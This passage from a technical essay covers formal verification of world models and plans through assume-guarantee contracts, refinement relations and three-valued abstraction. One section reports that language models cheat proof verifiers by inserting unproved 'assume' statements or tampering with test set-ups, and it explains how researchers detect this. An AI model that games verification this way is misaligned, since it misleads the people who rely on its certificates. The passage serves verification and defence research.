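The algorithm is also limited to worlds divided into discrete positions, and it builds the whole graph explicitly, which becomes infeasible for large systems. Seshia acknowledges that the sensor model is highly simplified, which matters when safety depends on noticing a broken assumption.

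### AI-written proofs with added assumptions

An AI system that writes proofs can also add assumptions, which is often the easiest way to get a proof accepted if that is its only goal. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, has an "assume" statement that makes it accept a fact without proof. *TLA-Verus* (2026) explains that programmers need it to state trusted facts about hardware, libraries and the environment, which lie outside the code being verified. But if someone assumes a plain falsehood, Verus will report no errors whatever the program does.

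*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes adding assumptions as a common way language models cheat in proofs. In one example, a function has to report whether every number in a list is below a threshold. Near the end, the model inserted a line that assumes every number is below the threshold, which is what it had to prove. The assumption is true there, because the preceding loop returns "false" if it finds a number that is too large. But the Verus verifier would have accepted the same line even if the loop had checked nothing.

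Detection is mostly bookkeeping. The researchers behind that example list the assumptions in the program before and after the model works on it, and look for new ones. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) reports that agents sometimes try to cheat the test set-up in experiments with the proof assistants Rocq and Lean. Its checking system recompiles each Rocq proof in a clean directory, has Rocq print every axiom the theorem rests on, and compares them with a list of permitted axioms. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) uses a script that rejects known tricks before the proof checker runs. Others also try to prevent the problem. The instructions in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) include guardrails against unproved assumptions.

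It is harder to establish how often models do this. A benchmark that rejects such proofs counts them with all other failures, so its success rate doesn't show how many attempts added an assumption. On the 849 standard proof tasks in *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), which come from real Rust systems, success rates ranged from 17% for the weakest model to 94% for Claude Opus 4.5, and the models available now are stronger. When models can find proofs this easily, the assumptions deserve most of a reviewer's attention.

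*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) reports on a related problem. Of the AI-written programs that a verifier accepted, 79.8% were correct, and the great majority of the others would have worked under some extra assumption. Five of them, for instance, gave a directory to a user who did not exist, and would have been correct if the user had existed. The verifier allowed for these assumptions itself, without the models writing them into a proof, and listed them in its output, where a person could see that the user had to exist and object. Somebody has to read that list, because about one in five accepted programs was still wrong.

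People leave assumptions in proofs as well. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) describes a linked list that the researchers verified by hand as an exercise in learning Verus. Their first version kept nine assumptions, all about whether every item could still be reached after a change to the list. Such assumptions are much less harmful when they are accurately labelled. *Viverra* (2026), a tool that generates code together with facts about it, distinguishes facts it has verified outright from facts it has verified only by assuming that certain other assertions hold.

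Within a program, a verifier can often prove the assumption instead of relying on it. *Quokka* (2025) has a language model suggest a helpful statement about a loop, then has a verifier check whether the statement is true and whether the goal follows from it. The goal counts as proved only if both checks succeed. If the goal fails even with the statement assumed, Quokka can immediately report that the goal is false, because the assumption only reduces the cases to check, and any case that fails with it also fails without it.

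A team that verifies a sorting function can ban new assumptions, because everything relevant is in the code. That ban wouldn't work for a world model, because the model consists of assumptions and most updates add or remove some. A script can report that an AI system has raised the lower limit for *b* from 4 to 6, but it can't judge whether the new limit is correct, because that depends on facts about the world, such as whether roads get wet.

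### What vacuity checks catch and miss

A proof is vacuous if it succeeds for a trivial reason, such as assumptions that contradict each other. The simplest vacuity check, described earlier, is to retry the proof with an arbitrary conclusion. It catches the case where the AI system assumes a plain falsehood and the case where the two engineers' assumptions together leave no possible value for *b*. Assumption mining needs this check too, because an algorithm that keeps forbidding environment moves could in principle leave the environment with none.

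A finer check looks for parts of the specification that are never triggered. Engineers who verify a chip design usually constrain its inputs, because the verifier would otherwise consider signals that the neighbouring circuits never send. Suppose the specification requires the chip to answer every request within three clock cycles. If the constraints exclude all requests, the chip passes even if it never answers anything. The simple check for contradictions finds nothing wrong, because the constraints are consistent with a world without requests. The engineers also have to check that the verifier can produce at least one behaviour in which a request occurs. If it can't, they have over-constrained the inputs.

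Fonseca and colleagues found an assertion with a similar defect in a client program for Chapar. The program is meant to check that anyone who can see a post about a new photo can also see the photo. Instead, it mistakenly checked the post again, inside a branch that runs only if the post is there, so the assertion was always true and could never have revealed a fault.

They also used negative testing, in which the tester breaks the system on purpose and checks that the verifier rejects it. When they changed seven lines to disable the part of IronFleet that recognises duplicate requests, the program still passed verification, because the specification had never required that part. The same technique works for a world model. The tester can give the verifier a clearly dangerous plan and check whether the plan gets a certificate.

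All of these checks can expose a model or specification that demands too little to be credible, but they cannot expose an assumption that is possible yet false, such as that a network never duplicates a packet or that a laptop receives message 3 only once. Models built on these assumptions still allow many behaviours, and real faults in a protocol still show up in them. The simple check also misses the AI system that assumed its own conclusion about the list of numbers. That assumption contradicts nothing, so if an arbitrary statement replaced the conclusion, the proof would fail, as it should in an honest proof.

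The range [6, 8] also passes. The model is not empty, and the verifier rejects a reckless plan that brakes 8 m before the obstacle, because at *b* = 6 the car needs 8.3 m to stop. But the verifier still certifies the plan that brakes at 10 m.

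## Assume-guarantee contracts and their two opposite directions

A certificate for the range [6, 8] establishes that the car stops before the obstacle if its brakes always slow it by at least 6 m/s². Engineers who assemble systems from parts made by different companies have a standard form for such conditional statements, the assume-guarantee contract, which lists the condition and the promise separately. Separating them makes it easier to see which way each may safely change.

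### Contracts, implementations and environments

In *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) developed a theory of contracts for industries such as car and aircraft manufacture, where poorly matched subsystems from different suppliers had caused errors late in development, delays and extra cost. A contract specifies what each supplier must build and what that supplier may rely on. For example, a brake supplier might promise that the brakes will slow the car at 4 m/s² or more as long as the disc stays below 300 °C.

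Formally, a contract *C* = (*A*, *G*) is a pair of sets of behaviours. The assumption *A* contains the behaviours in which the surroundings meet the supplier's requirements (here, a disc below 300 °C). The guarantee *G* contains the behaviours in which the component does its job.

- A component with behaviours *P* implements the contract if *P* ∩ *A* ⊆ *G*.
- Surroundings with behaviours *R* are a valid environment for the contract if *R* ⊆ *A*.

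If both conditions hold, the component does its job in those surroundings, by the same argument that carries a certificate over to reality.

The contract requires nothing of the component outside *A*. If the disc reaches 350 °C, the brakes may fail completely and still implement the contract. The largest possible implementation is therefore *G* ∪ ¬*A*, where ¬*A* is the set of all behaviours outside *A*. A contract is in saturated form when its guarantee includes ¬*A*. Replacing *G* with *G* ∪ ¬*A* puts any contract into this form without changing its implementations or its valid environments.

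### When one contract refines another

A contract *C*′ = (*A*′, *G*′) refines *C* = (*A*, *G*) when

*A*′ ⊇ *A* and *G*′ ⊆ *G*.

The assumption may grow and the guarantee may shrink. The brake supplier could refine its contract by promising 4.5 m/s² for discs up to 400 °C. Every implementation of the new contract also implements the old one, because if *P* ∩ *A*′ ⊆ *G*′, then

*P* ∩ *A* ⊆ *P* ∩ *A*′ ⊆ *G*′ ⊆ *G*.

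Every environment that is valid under the old contract is also valid under the new one, because *R* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *A*′. A carmaker whose discs never exceed 300 °C can therefore switch to the new brakes without checking anything.

For saturated contracts, the converse also holds. Suppose that every implementation of *C*′ implements *C*, and every environment of *C* is valid for *C*′. The set *G*′ is an implementation of *C*′, so it implements *C* and lies inside *G*. The set *A* is an environment of *C*, so it is valid for *C*′ and lies inside *A*′. Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021) proved this equivalence in the proof assistant Coq in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*.

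Without saturation, the comparison can miss a refinement. Suppose the new brakes give 4.5 m/s² up to 300 °C but only 3.5 m/s² between 300 °C and 400 °C. The new guarantee then allows 3.5 m/s² with a disc above 300 °C, which the unsaturated old guarantee excludes. But the old contract only covered discs up to 300 °C, so the carmaker has lost nothing. The saturated old guarantee allows every behaviour with a disc above 300 °C, so the comparison correctly finds that the new contract refines the old one.

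Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023) explain in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* that a more refined specification is one that is harder to meet. A contract with a wider assumption is therefore more refined, because a component that has to work in more environments is harder to build. Benveniste and colleagues reserved "refinement" for components with fewer behaviours and called the relation between contracts "dominance". Later authors use "refinement" for both, which is confusing because a smaller assumption makes a contract weaker.

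### The same reversal in programming

Programmers know this reversal, called contravariance, from the types of functions. Henzinger's lecture slides *Interface-based Design 2* start with a component that accepts any even number and returns some natural number. A component that accepts every natural number and returns only odd ones can replace it. Callers were sending even numbers, which the replacement accepts, and they could already handle any natural number, including the odd ones it returns. A replacement that accepted fewer inputs or returned a wider range of outputs could break a caller.

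Henzinger contrasts this with process refinement, which compares the behaviours of whole components and doesn't reverse anything. He concludes that refinement has to be contravariant if separate teams are to replace their components independently and have them still fit together.

*Interface Automata* (de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2001) extended the idea from single values to the order of calls. For instance, a file component may expect its client to open a file before reading it, and to close it before opening it again. A version that also tolerates a second "open" assumes less about its clients. One interface refines another if it assumes less about incoming calls and guarantees more about outgoing ones. De Alfaro and Henzinger check this step by step using a relation called alternating simulation.

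### The world model as the assumption

A world model *M* can serve as the assumption *A*, and the safety specification *S* as the guarantee *G*. A certificate proves that *P* ∩ *M* ⊆ *S*, which means that the plan *P* implements the contract (*M*, *S*). The condition *R* ⊆ *M*, that the model covers reality, means that reality is a valid environment for this contract.

Taken alone, the [6, 8] model refines the [4, 8] model because it allows fewer behaviours. But the contract becomes weaker, because its assumption is narrower and its specification is the same. In saturated form, its guarantee also grows to include every history in which the brakes are weaker than 6 m/s², whatever the car does. The wet-road crash at *b* = 4.5 is one of these histories. The 10 m plan passes because the new contract is easier to meet.

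Refinement and safe updates therefore do not conflict if a library's updates must refine the contract but need not refine the model. An update may then widen *M*, tighten *S*, or do both. Any plan certified under the new contract is safe wherever the old model was accurate.

The rule protects the people who use plans, but the people who wrote them have to prove them again under each new contract. If the specification is unchanged, they only need to check the added behaviours, because the old certificate still covers the rest. When the range grows from [4, 8] to [3, 8], the added behaviours are the values of *b* from 3 up to 4. The 13 m plan fails for values below about 3.85, but a plan that brakes 17 m before the obstacle passes for all of them.

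As a complete policy for updates, the rule is both too strict and too weak. It rejects the sound narrowing to [4.4, 8] and accepts the inadequate widening from [6, 8] to [5.5, 8], because it compares two contracts without checking either against actual brakes.

The algebra of contracts cannot prove that *R* ⊆ *A*, because it takes *A* as given, even when *A* is absurd. In Benveniste and colleagues' ordering, the weakest contract has an empty assumption, and every component implements it. An algorithm can even choose *A* so that the proof succeeds, as assumption mining does. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) likewise compute an assumption, as weak as possible, that makes an unachievable specification achievable.

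### Statements about the world and statements about the machine

"Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, sets out a software engineering distinction that is useful for this problem, between indicative and optative statements. According to the University of Waterloo's course page *Terminology*, an indicative statement describes the environment as it would be without the machine or in spite of it. An optative statement describes the environment as people would like it to be because of the machine. Zave emphasises that requirements are entirely about the environment, so both kinds of statement can concern the same lift, road or network.

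*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses a lift as an example. The customer wants the lift to stop level with the floor, which is optative. The engineers also know two indicative facts, that a sensor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor and that the car rises another 8 inches after the motor switches off. If the program switches the motor off as soon as the sensor responds, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. In general, Jackson says, the requirement must follow from the description of the environment together with the specification of the machine. A certificate has the same structure, with the world model describing the environment.

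An engineer may refine an optative statement by tightening it, because they can then build a machine that makes the stricter statement true. If passengers should see the doors start to open within 0.5 seconds, nobody will object to 0.3. But if someone changes "another 8 inches" to "another 7 inches" in the description of the lift, the lift will still rise 8. A world model is indicative, like that description, so a stricter version needs evidence.

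Jackson explains why it is hard to get indicative statements right. Manufacturers build computers carefully so that people can rely on the formal description in the manual. Nobody has done this for the physical world, where any general statement may have an unlimited number of exceptions. Jackson also requires the description to hold once the system is in operation, when the machine may have changed the world around it, and mentions that new systems change traffic patterns and human habits in ways that are hard to predict. A model of how drivers behave could be accurate today and wrong once many of the cars around them brake automatically.

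### Assumptions that other components can satisfy

Whether a statement is indicative also depends on who is using it. The carmaker treats brake strength as a fact about its software's environment, but the brake supplier can make a stronger guarantee about the brakes and meet it. When two components work together, the guarantee of one may satisfy some of the other's assumptions, so only the remaining assumptions are about the outside world.

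This needs care when components rely on each other. Suppose two robots share a corridor, and each one's contract requires it to keep to its own side if the other does. If both swerve and collide, neither has broken its contract, because each one's assumption was false. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) proves exactly when local contracts of the kind it studies are enough to ensure the goal of a whole network. Each part's guarantee must satisfy its neighbours' assumptions, and there must be no loop of parts in which each can violate the next one's assumption, as the two robots can.

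Software can now work out many of the remaining assumptions. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that can compute the contract of a combined system from the contracts of its parts, or work out what a missing part would have to do. Until recently, the tool could not handle contracts about behaviour over time. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) adds support for such contracts in GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic. A GR(1) contract may contain conditions on the starting state, conditions that must always hold, and "liveness" conditions that must come true again and again, forever.

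Their main example is an emergency-braking system. A supervisor sets a speed, and the vehicle follows it to within 0.5 m/s. A warning signal is on when the nearest obstacle is between 10 m and 15 m away, and an urgent signal is on when it is closer. When neither signal is on, the supervisor commands a speed in m/s between a tenth and a fifth of the distance in metres. The vehicle's contract, however, assumes that any command to move is for at least 2 m/s. At 16 m the supervisor may command 1.6 m/s, so its contract doesn't guarantee what the vehicle's contract assumes.

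The tool finds this mismatch and adds the weakest assumption that removes it, that the obstacle is at least 20 m away whenever both signals are off. Neither component's contract contains this assumption. Since both signals are off beyond 15 m, the assumption implies that the obstacle is never between 15 m and 20 m away.

That assumption is false for a car driving towards a stationary obstacle. Under the combined contract's bounds, a car 20 m away will be between 15.5 m and 18.5 m away one second later, which is within the range the assumption rules out. A car that starts further back will also enter this range, because it can't travel far enough in one second to skip it. Many of the numbers are illustrative, and the tool correctly exposed the condition. But the later proof that the system meets its safety target also depends on this condition, and a person has to notice that it is unrealistic.

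In this case the engineers could avoid the assumption by changing the supervisor. If it never commanded a moving vehicle to go slower than 2 m/s, which its upper limit allows at these distances, the mismatch would disappear. This change would replace a false assumption about obstacles with a guarantee that the supervisor can meet.

The computations for this example took a median of 0.93 seconds, but others can take much longer when the tool has to eliminate many internal variables. In one set of tests with true-or-false variables, the time rose from 0.06 seconds for two variables to 27 seconds for six and more than ten minutes for eight. The tool's check of whether one contract refines another is sound but incomplete, so a positive answer is reliable, while a negative one means only that the tool found no proof.

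### Guarantees that exclude the environment

Requiring a new contract to refine the old one leaves a loophole, because a guarantee can also restrict the environment. *Contract Replaceability for Ensuring Independent Design using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Yu, Incer and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) illustrates the problem with a small example. A system will receive inputs *x* ≥ 2 and should return 4*x*. One supplier must double the input whenever *x* ≥ 0, and another must double the result. The first supplier refines its contract so that it assumes only *x* ≥ −5 and guarantees that the output is 2*x* and that *x* < 1.

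The new assumption is wider and the new guarantee is narrower, so the change is a valid refinement. But the component now has no behaviour for the inputs it will receive. Yu and colleagues call this a vacuous implementation. It formally satisfies the system's contract, just as every plan passes in an empty world model.

To prevent this, they first require the original assumption and the new saturated guarantee to have at least one behaviour in common, a condition they call replaceability. It does not carry over from one refinement to the next. If one contract assumes *x* ≥ 0, a refinement may work only up to *x* = 4, and a further refinement only up to *x* = −1. Each shares some inputs with the one before, but the last shares none with the first. Their stronger condition requires that, for every input the original assumption allows, the new guarantee contain at least one behaviour. This condition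 carries over through any number of refinements.

Safety engineers need the stronger condition. Suppose the colleague leaves the world model at [4, 8] and changes the specification to "the car stops before the obstacle, and *b* is at least 6". This refines the contract, because the set of acceptable behaviours has shrunk. If the colleague also describes the 10 m plan only for *b* ≥ 6, the verifier will certify it, which is the same result as with the bad narrowing even though the model hasn't changed. Simple replaceability still holds, because behaviours remain for values from 6 to 8, but the stronger condition fails, because none remains for *b* = 4.5.

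Suppliers can satisfy the stronger condition by using what Yu and colleagues call receptive contracts, whose guarantees contain a behaviour for every input their own assumptions allow. Making every contract receptive is enough when components are connected in a chain, but not when outputs feed back into inputs. In their counterexample, one component sets *y* = *b* + 1 and the other sets *b* = *y* + 1. Each is receptive on its own, but no pair of numbers satisfies both equations. Yu and colleagues leave the extra conditions for feedback systems to future work.

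### Controllers that break their own assumptions

A controller can also satisfy a contract by making its assumption false. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show this with two robots in a six-cell maze. The controlled robot has to keep visiting two opposite corners. The other robot is part of the environment and is assumed to keep visiting the remaining two corners. Both have to pass through the same two middle cells, so the assumption implies that the other robot will always eventually move out of the way.

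The researchers gave this problem to slugs, a tool that generates controllers from GR(1) specifications. In the resulting strategy, the controlled robot waits for the other one to move to the upper part of the maze, then drives to one of the other robot's corners and stays there forever. If the other robot doesn't leave immediately, the controlled robot parks in the middle passage instead. Either way, the controlled robot doesn't complete its own task, but it prevents the other robot from completing its visits, which makes the assumption false and so satisfies the contract.

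*R* ⊆ *A* has to hold while the plan is running, as Jackson requires of his environment descriptions. Under this plan, the other robot gets stuck in some real histories, and these lie outside *A*. Someone who tested that robot alone would see it visit both its corners and wrongly conclude that the assumption was true.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) proposes that a controller should, besides being correct, allow or help the environment to fulfil its assumptions where possible. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) ranks controllers by how much they depend on the environment, so one that meets its guarantees whatever the environment does ranks above one that meets them only if the assumptions hold.

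Majumdar and colleagues require the controller to be "non-conflicting", meaning that after any finite history, the environment must still have some way to meet its liveness assumptions. In the maze, their algorithm finds the strategy the designer wanted, in which the robots take turns in the passage. The algorithm's worst-case running time grows with the square of the problem size, the same rate as the standard method.

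The non-conflicting condition cannot be written into *A* or *G*, because it concerns which continuations remain possible, not whether any single behaviour is acceptable. Ordinary program refinement, which removes behaviours, can destroy it. Majumdar and colleagues give an example in which the environment can always still reach its goal, but no longer can once every behaviour is removed except a single endless loop that avoids the goal. Anyone who refines a controller this way therefore has to check the condition again.

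Engineers can also look for the problem in the specification before generating a controller. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a check that uses only the assumptions to test whether a controller could force the environment to violate them. If so, the check identifies whether the controller can do this from every permitted start or only from some later state, and what kind of assumption the environment would violate. A separate audit examines the finished controller for strategies that make no progress towards the designer's goal.

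An environment may violate an assumption without the controller causing it. The contract then places no limits on what the controller does, so *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) treats repair as a search for a new contract. Earlier work that it describes first weakens the assumptions until they allow the observed violation, then looks for guarantees that a controller can still meet, which may also have to be weaker. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies specification repair to shields, which are controllers that keep a learning system within its safety rules. Shields also depend on assumptions about the environment.

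## When widening is the unsound direction

So far, the tyres and the road have determined the value of *b*, so a wider range has made the plan harder to verify. If the plan sets *b* instead, a wider range makes verification easier, because the verifier needs to find only one value that works.

### Actions that exist only in the model

Suppose a model lets the plan choose any steady deceleration up to 4 m/s², which is too weak to stop the car in time if braking starts 10 m before the obstacle. A colleague then raises the limit to 8 m/s². In the model, a plan that brakes at 8 m/s² from 10 m away now stops in time, so the verifier certifies it. But the real brakes deliver at most 7.5 m/s², and only 4.5 m/s² on a wet road, so the car hits the obstacle.

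By the test for the basic case, the new model is better because it includes all the real histories the old one left out, in which the car brakes at 6 or 7 m/s² on a dry road. The earlier derivation also still holds. The car never brakes at 8 m/s², so no real history follows this plan, and *P* ∩ *R* is empty and lies inside *S*. The certificate is therefore correct, even though the car cannot carry out the plan.

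Narrowing the list of choices does much less damage than widening it. If the choices stop at 3 m/s², a plan that starts at 13 m loses its certificate even though it would have worked.

An update can be unsound without adding or removing any behaviour. The range [4, 8] describes the same histories whether the road determines the value or the plan sets it. If someone rewrites the model so that the plan sets it, the 10 m plan passes.

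Alur, Henzinger and colleagues give a similar example in *Alternating Refinement Relations* (1998). Two processes each control one true-or-false variable, which starts false and which the process may switch to true. In a variant, the second process sets both variables while both are false. The two systems can go through the same histories, but in the variant the first process can no longer keep its variable false. To judge an update, we therefore need to know who makes each choice as well as which behaviours the model allows.

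### Alternating simulation

Alur and colleagues defined alternating simulation so that a component cannot refine its specification merely by refusing inputs. They describe it as a game between two players, here a challenger who tries to expose a flaw in the model and a defender who tries to show that the model is sound. Each round has four steps:

1. The challenger chooses an action that the model offers the plan.
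2. The defender chooses an action that the plan could take in reality.
3. The challenger chooses how the real environment responds.
4. The defender chooses a response in the model that leads to a matching situation.

The model passes if the defender can keep answering however long the game goes on. Steps 1 and 2 test whether the plan's options are real, and steps 3 and 4 test whether the model includes what the environment can do.

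With the limit raised to 8 m/s², the challenger wins in one round. The challenger chooses 8 m/s² in the model, and the defender's best reply in reality is full braking. The challenger then makes the road wet, so the real car slows at only 4.5 m/s². The defender has to match this in the model, but the model has no response in which a car that chose 8 m/s² slows at only 4.5 m/s².

Alur and colleagues prove that the relation holds between a model and reality exactly when the plan can enforce in reality every property it can enforce in the model, whatever the environment does, provided the property can be expressed in their alternating-time temporal logic. If the environment makes all the choices, the relation reduces to a step-by-step version of over-approximation. It reverses if the plan makes all the choices, so that every behaviour of the model must exist in reality. Most world models lie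 between these extremes.

A computer can check the relation between two finite models in polynomial time, so a library can use this check to compare two versions of a model.

### Feedback refinement relations

In step 2, the defender may answer an action in the model with a different real one. The controller has to find that real action while the system is running, and it may not have the information to do so. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) gives an example with three real states, the first of which we can call the goal. In the second state, action 1 leads to the goal and action 0 leaves the system where it is. In the third state, the effects of the two actions are swapped. The model merges the second and third states into one, from which action 0 leads to the goal.

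This model passes the game because each state has a real action that leads to the goal. But a controller that receives only the merged state cannot determine which action to use. Reissig and colleagues therefore require the real action to be the same as the model's.

Let *U*(*s*) be the set of actions the model offers in state *s*, and *F*(*s*, *u*) the set of outcomes it allows for action *u*. Let *U*ᵣ and *F*ᵣ be the same sets in reality. If the model and reality use the same states, a feedback refinement relation consists of two conditions:

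- *U*(*s*) ⊆ *U*ᵣ(*s*). Every action the model offers must exist in reality.
- *F*ᵣ(*s*, *u*) ⊆ *F*(*s*, *u*) for every *u* in *U*(*s*). For each of these actions, the model must include every real outcome.

If one state of the model stands for many real states, the conditions must hold for each of them. The conditions on inputs and outputs run in opposite directions, as they do in contract refinement, and Reissig and colleagues cite the same principle of "accepting more inputs and generating fewer outputs". Here reality is the refined component, so it must accept every input the model allows and produce only outputs the model allows.

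For example, a car is 10 m from an obstacle, and its controller operates the brakes but not the steering. There are three states (approaching, clear and crashed) and two actions (brake and swerve). The table shows where each action can lead from the approaching state.

| | Brake | Swerve | Certified plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | clear or crashed | impossible | |
| Model A | clear or crashed | not offered | none |
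| Model B | clear | not offered | brake |
| Model C | clear or crashed | clear | swerve |

Model A meets both conditions. It correctly certifies no plan, since no plan is safe from this position. Model B is narrower than A because it leaves out a real outcome of braking, which breaks the second condition. Model C is wider than A because it includes an action the car doesn't have, which breaks the first. Both B and C certify a plan that can end in a crash.

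### The rule for an update

Suppose the old model meets both conditions, and let *U*′ and *F*′ describe the new one. Reissig and colleagues prove that the relation is transitive. The new model therefore meets both conditions too if the old model is related to it in the same way as reality is to the old model:

*U*′(*s*) ⊆ *U*(*s*) ⊆ *U*ᵣ(*s*), and

*F*ᵣ(*s*, *u*) ⊆ *F*(*s*, *u*) ⊆ *F*′(*s*, *u*) for every *u* in *U*′(*s*).

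An update may withdraw actions and add outcomes without new evidence. To add an action, engineers need evidence that the system can carry it out and that the model lists all its outcomes. To remove an outcome from an action that stays in the model, they need evidence that the outcome cannot happen. Withdrawing an action also removes its outcomes, which is harmless because no plan certified in the new model will use that action.

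When the conditions hold, a controller designed for the model works unchanged on the real system through a quantizer, a component that reports which state of the model the real system is in. Reissig and colleagues also prove that if every controller designed for the model works this way, the conditions must hold, so no weaker conditions would let engineers use all such controllers unchanged.

Calbert, Girard and Jungers (2024), in *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control*, point out that this simple set-up forces the controller to choose the same action for all real states that the model merges. If those states tend to drift apart, the model has to include so many outcomes that the verifier may find no safe plan. When the controller can measure the exact state, a looser relation that lets it adjust each action to that state may work better.

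The new conditions also make the empty model harmless, whereas in the basic case the verifier passed every plan under it. An action with no outcomes now counts as unavailable, so an empty model has no available actions. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (Meyer, Girard and Witrant, 2017) defines a safety controller as one that uses only available actions and whose every outcome is a safe state from which it can continue in the same way. An empty model has no such states, so the verifier cannot certify a plan from any starting point.

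Engineers can avoid most doubts about the first condition by defining actions as commands. A controller can normally send the command "brake at 8 m/s²" whatever the brakes then do, so the action exists, and braking at only 4.5 m/s² on a wet road is one of the outcomes the model must include. If the list of commands never changes, the only remaining question is whether the model includes every outcome, so widening is again the safe direction.

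But the engineers then have to describe what happens after every command in every state. Chakrabarti, de Alfaro and colleagues (2002) make this objection in *Synchronous and Bidirectional Component Interfaces* to design methods that require every component to accept every input. Designers have to specify responses even to inputs they know will never occur.

Tests can reveal violations of either condition. In *Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement*, Janssen, Vaandrager and Tretmans (2019) describe a tester who sends inputs to a system and watches its outputs. The test refutes the model if the system refuses an input that it accepts according to the model, or produces an output that the model excludes. They consider alternating simulation itself hard to test, because it can distinguish systems that no realistic external test would.

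### Recording who makes each choice

A library can apply the update rule automatically only if its models record which choices belong to the plan. Smith and Nedunuri (2023), in *Model Refinement (Extended)*, use a notation that does this. Each action has the form

*s*′ = *f*(*s*, *u*, *e*),

where *s* is the current state and *s*′ the next one. The value *e* comes from the environment and ranges over a set they call unrefinable, because the designer has no power to shrink it. The controller chooses the value *u*, subject to a refinable constraint that the designer may tighten. The function *f* then determines the result.

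One of their examples is a buffer that smooths a flow of data packets. In each time unit, *e* packets arrive, where *e* is between zero and four, and the controller changes the outflow rate by *u* packets, where *u* is -1, 0 or 1. The buffer must never hold more than 20 packets, and the outflow must never exceed four per time unit.

Their software tightens the constraint on *u* until the requirements hold for every possible *e*, and finds the states from which this can succeed. If the outflow is zero, for instance, the buffer may hold at most 10 packets. In the worst case, four packets arrive in every time unit while the controller raises the outflow as fast as it can. The buffer then fills to 14, 17, 19 and 20, where it stays.

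If someone narrowed *e* to at most three packets, the same calculation would allow 14 packets at zero outflow. Two time units with four arrivals each would then bring the buffer to 21.

Without new evidence, an update to a world model may widen the range of *e* and tighten the constraint on *u*, but it must leave *f* unchanged. A library would have to enforce this rule itself, because Smith and Nedunuri's general definition of refinement compares whole actions, and an update that shrinks the range of *e* would satisfy it. They keep that range fixed only in the packet example.

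The labels also need review, because each one is a claim about the world. Relabeling braking strength from *e* to *u* lets the 10 m plan pass, and a script that compares only the ranges will miss the change.

### Requirements that something remain possible

Some requirements are that something must remain possible. For example, an operator must always be able to stop a machine, or a system must always be able to return to a known state. For these requirements, adding behaviours to the model can be a mistake even if the plan gets no new actions.

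Onderka and Ratschan (2024), in *Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement*, illustrate this kind of requirement with a simplified controller for aircraft landing gear. From every state the controller can reach, it should be able to reach one in which the gear is extended. The controller has a fault, modelled on one they found in a real program. If the aircraft loses power in flight with the gear retracted, the controller restarts in a state meant for extended gear. The pilot's lever is still set to "retract", and the controller moves into states from which it can't extend the gear until someone turns it off and on again.

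Suppose a world model of this controller also allows a step from the stuck states to a state with the gear extended. The model is wider than reality, so all its safety proofs remain sound. But it satisfies the recovery requirement, which the real controller violates.

Let *D* be the set of histories in which the desired event happens. The event is possible in the model if *P* ∩ *M* ∩ *D* is not empty. If *M* ⊆ *R*, the event is also possible in reality, because every history in that intersection is also in *R*. Knowing only that *R* ⊆ *M* isn't enough, because the histories in the intersection may all lie outside *R*. A simple possibility requirement therefore needs an under-approximation.

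The landing-gear requirement needs bounds in both directions because it requires a route to extended gear from every state the controller can reach. The model must include all of those states, and it must not include any route that doesn't exist in reality. A single set of behaviours can guarantee both only if it matches reality exactly.

Engineers should also ask who can make the desired event happen. Suppose a machine stops if the operator presses a button and an unreliable network delivers the signal. The machine can stop in this model, but most operators would want to be able to stop it whatever the network does. Alur and colleagues' logic can express this stronger requirement by treating the operator as the agent and everything else, including the plan, as the environment. The update rule then applies to the operator's actions. Adding a stop button to the model requires evidence that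 the real machine has one, and removing the outcome in which the signal gets lost requires evidence that the network is reliable.

### May and must transitions

When engineers cannot reduce a possibility requirement to something an agent can enforce, they can put both bounds into one model. Godefroid, Huth and Jagadeesan introduced a framework for this in *Abstraction-based Model Checking using Modal Transition Systems*. It can prove and disprove requirements that mix "always" and "possibly".

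Each state of such a model stands for a group of real states, and there are two kinds of transition. *Monotonic Abstraction-Refinement for CTL*, by Shoham and Grumberg (2004), defines them as follows:

- There is a **may transition** from group *a* to group *b* if at least one real state in *a* can lead to a state in *b*.
- There is a **must transition** from *a* to *b* if every real state in *a* can lead to some state in *b*.

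May transitions give an upper bound on what can happen, and must transitions give a lower bound. The model remains sound if it has extra may transitions or lacks some must transitions.

The verifier can answer "true", "false" or "unknown", which is why researchers call this three-valued abstraction. For requirements about the next step, it answers as follows, and "unknown" in all other cases:

| Requirement | True if | False if |
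|---|---|---|
| The gear is extended in every possible next state | All may transitions lead to extended gear | A must transition leads to retracted gear |
| The gear is extended in some possible next state | A must transition leads to extended gear | All may transitions lead to retracted gear |

A model with only may transitions cannot prove the requirement in the second row. It also cannot disprove the requirement in the first row, because the transition that violates it might not exist in reality.

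If nobody has tested a stop button, the engineers can include a may transition to the stopped state but no must transition. The model then allows for the button either working or failing, so the verifier reports "unknown" for the requirement that the operator can stop the machine until a test justifies adding the must transition.

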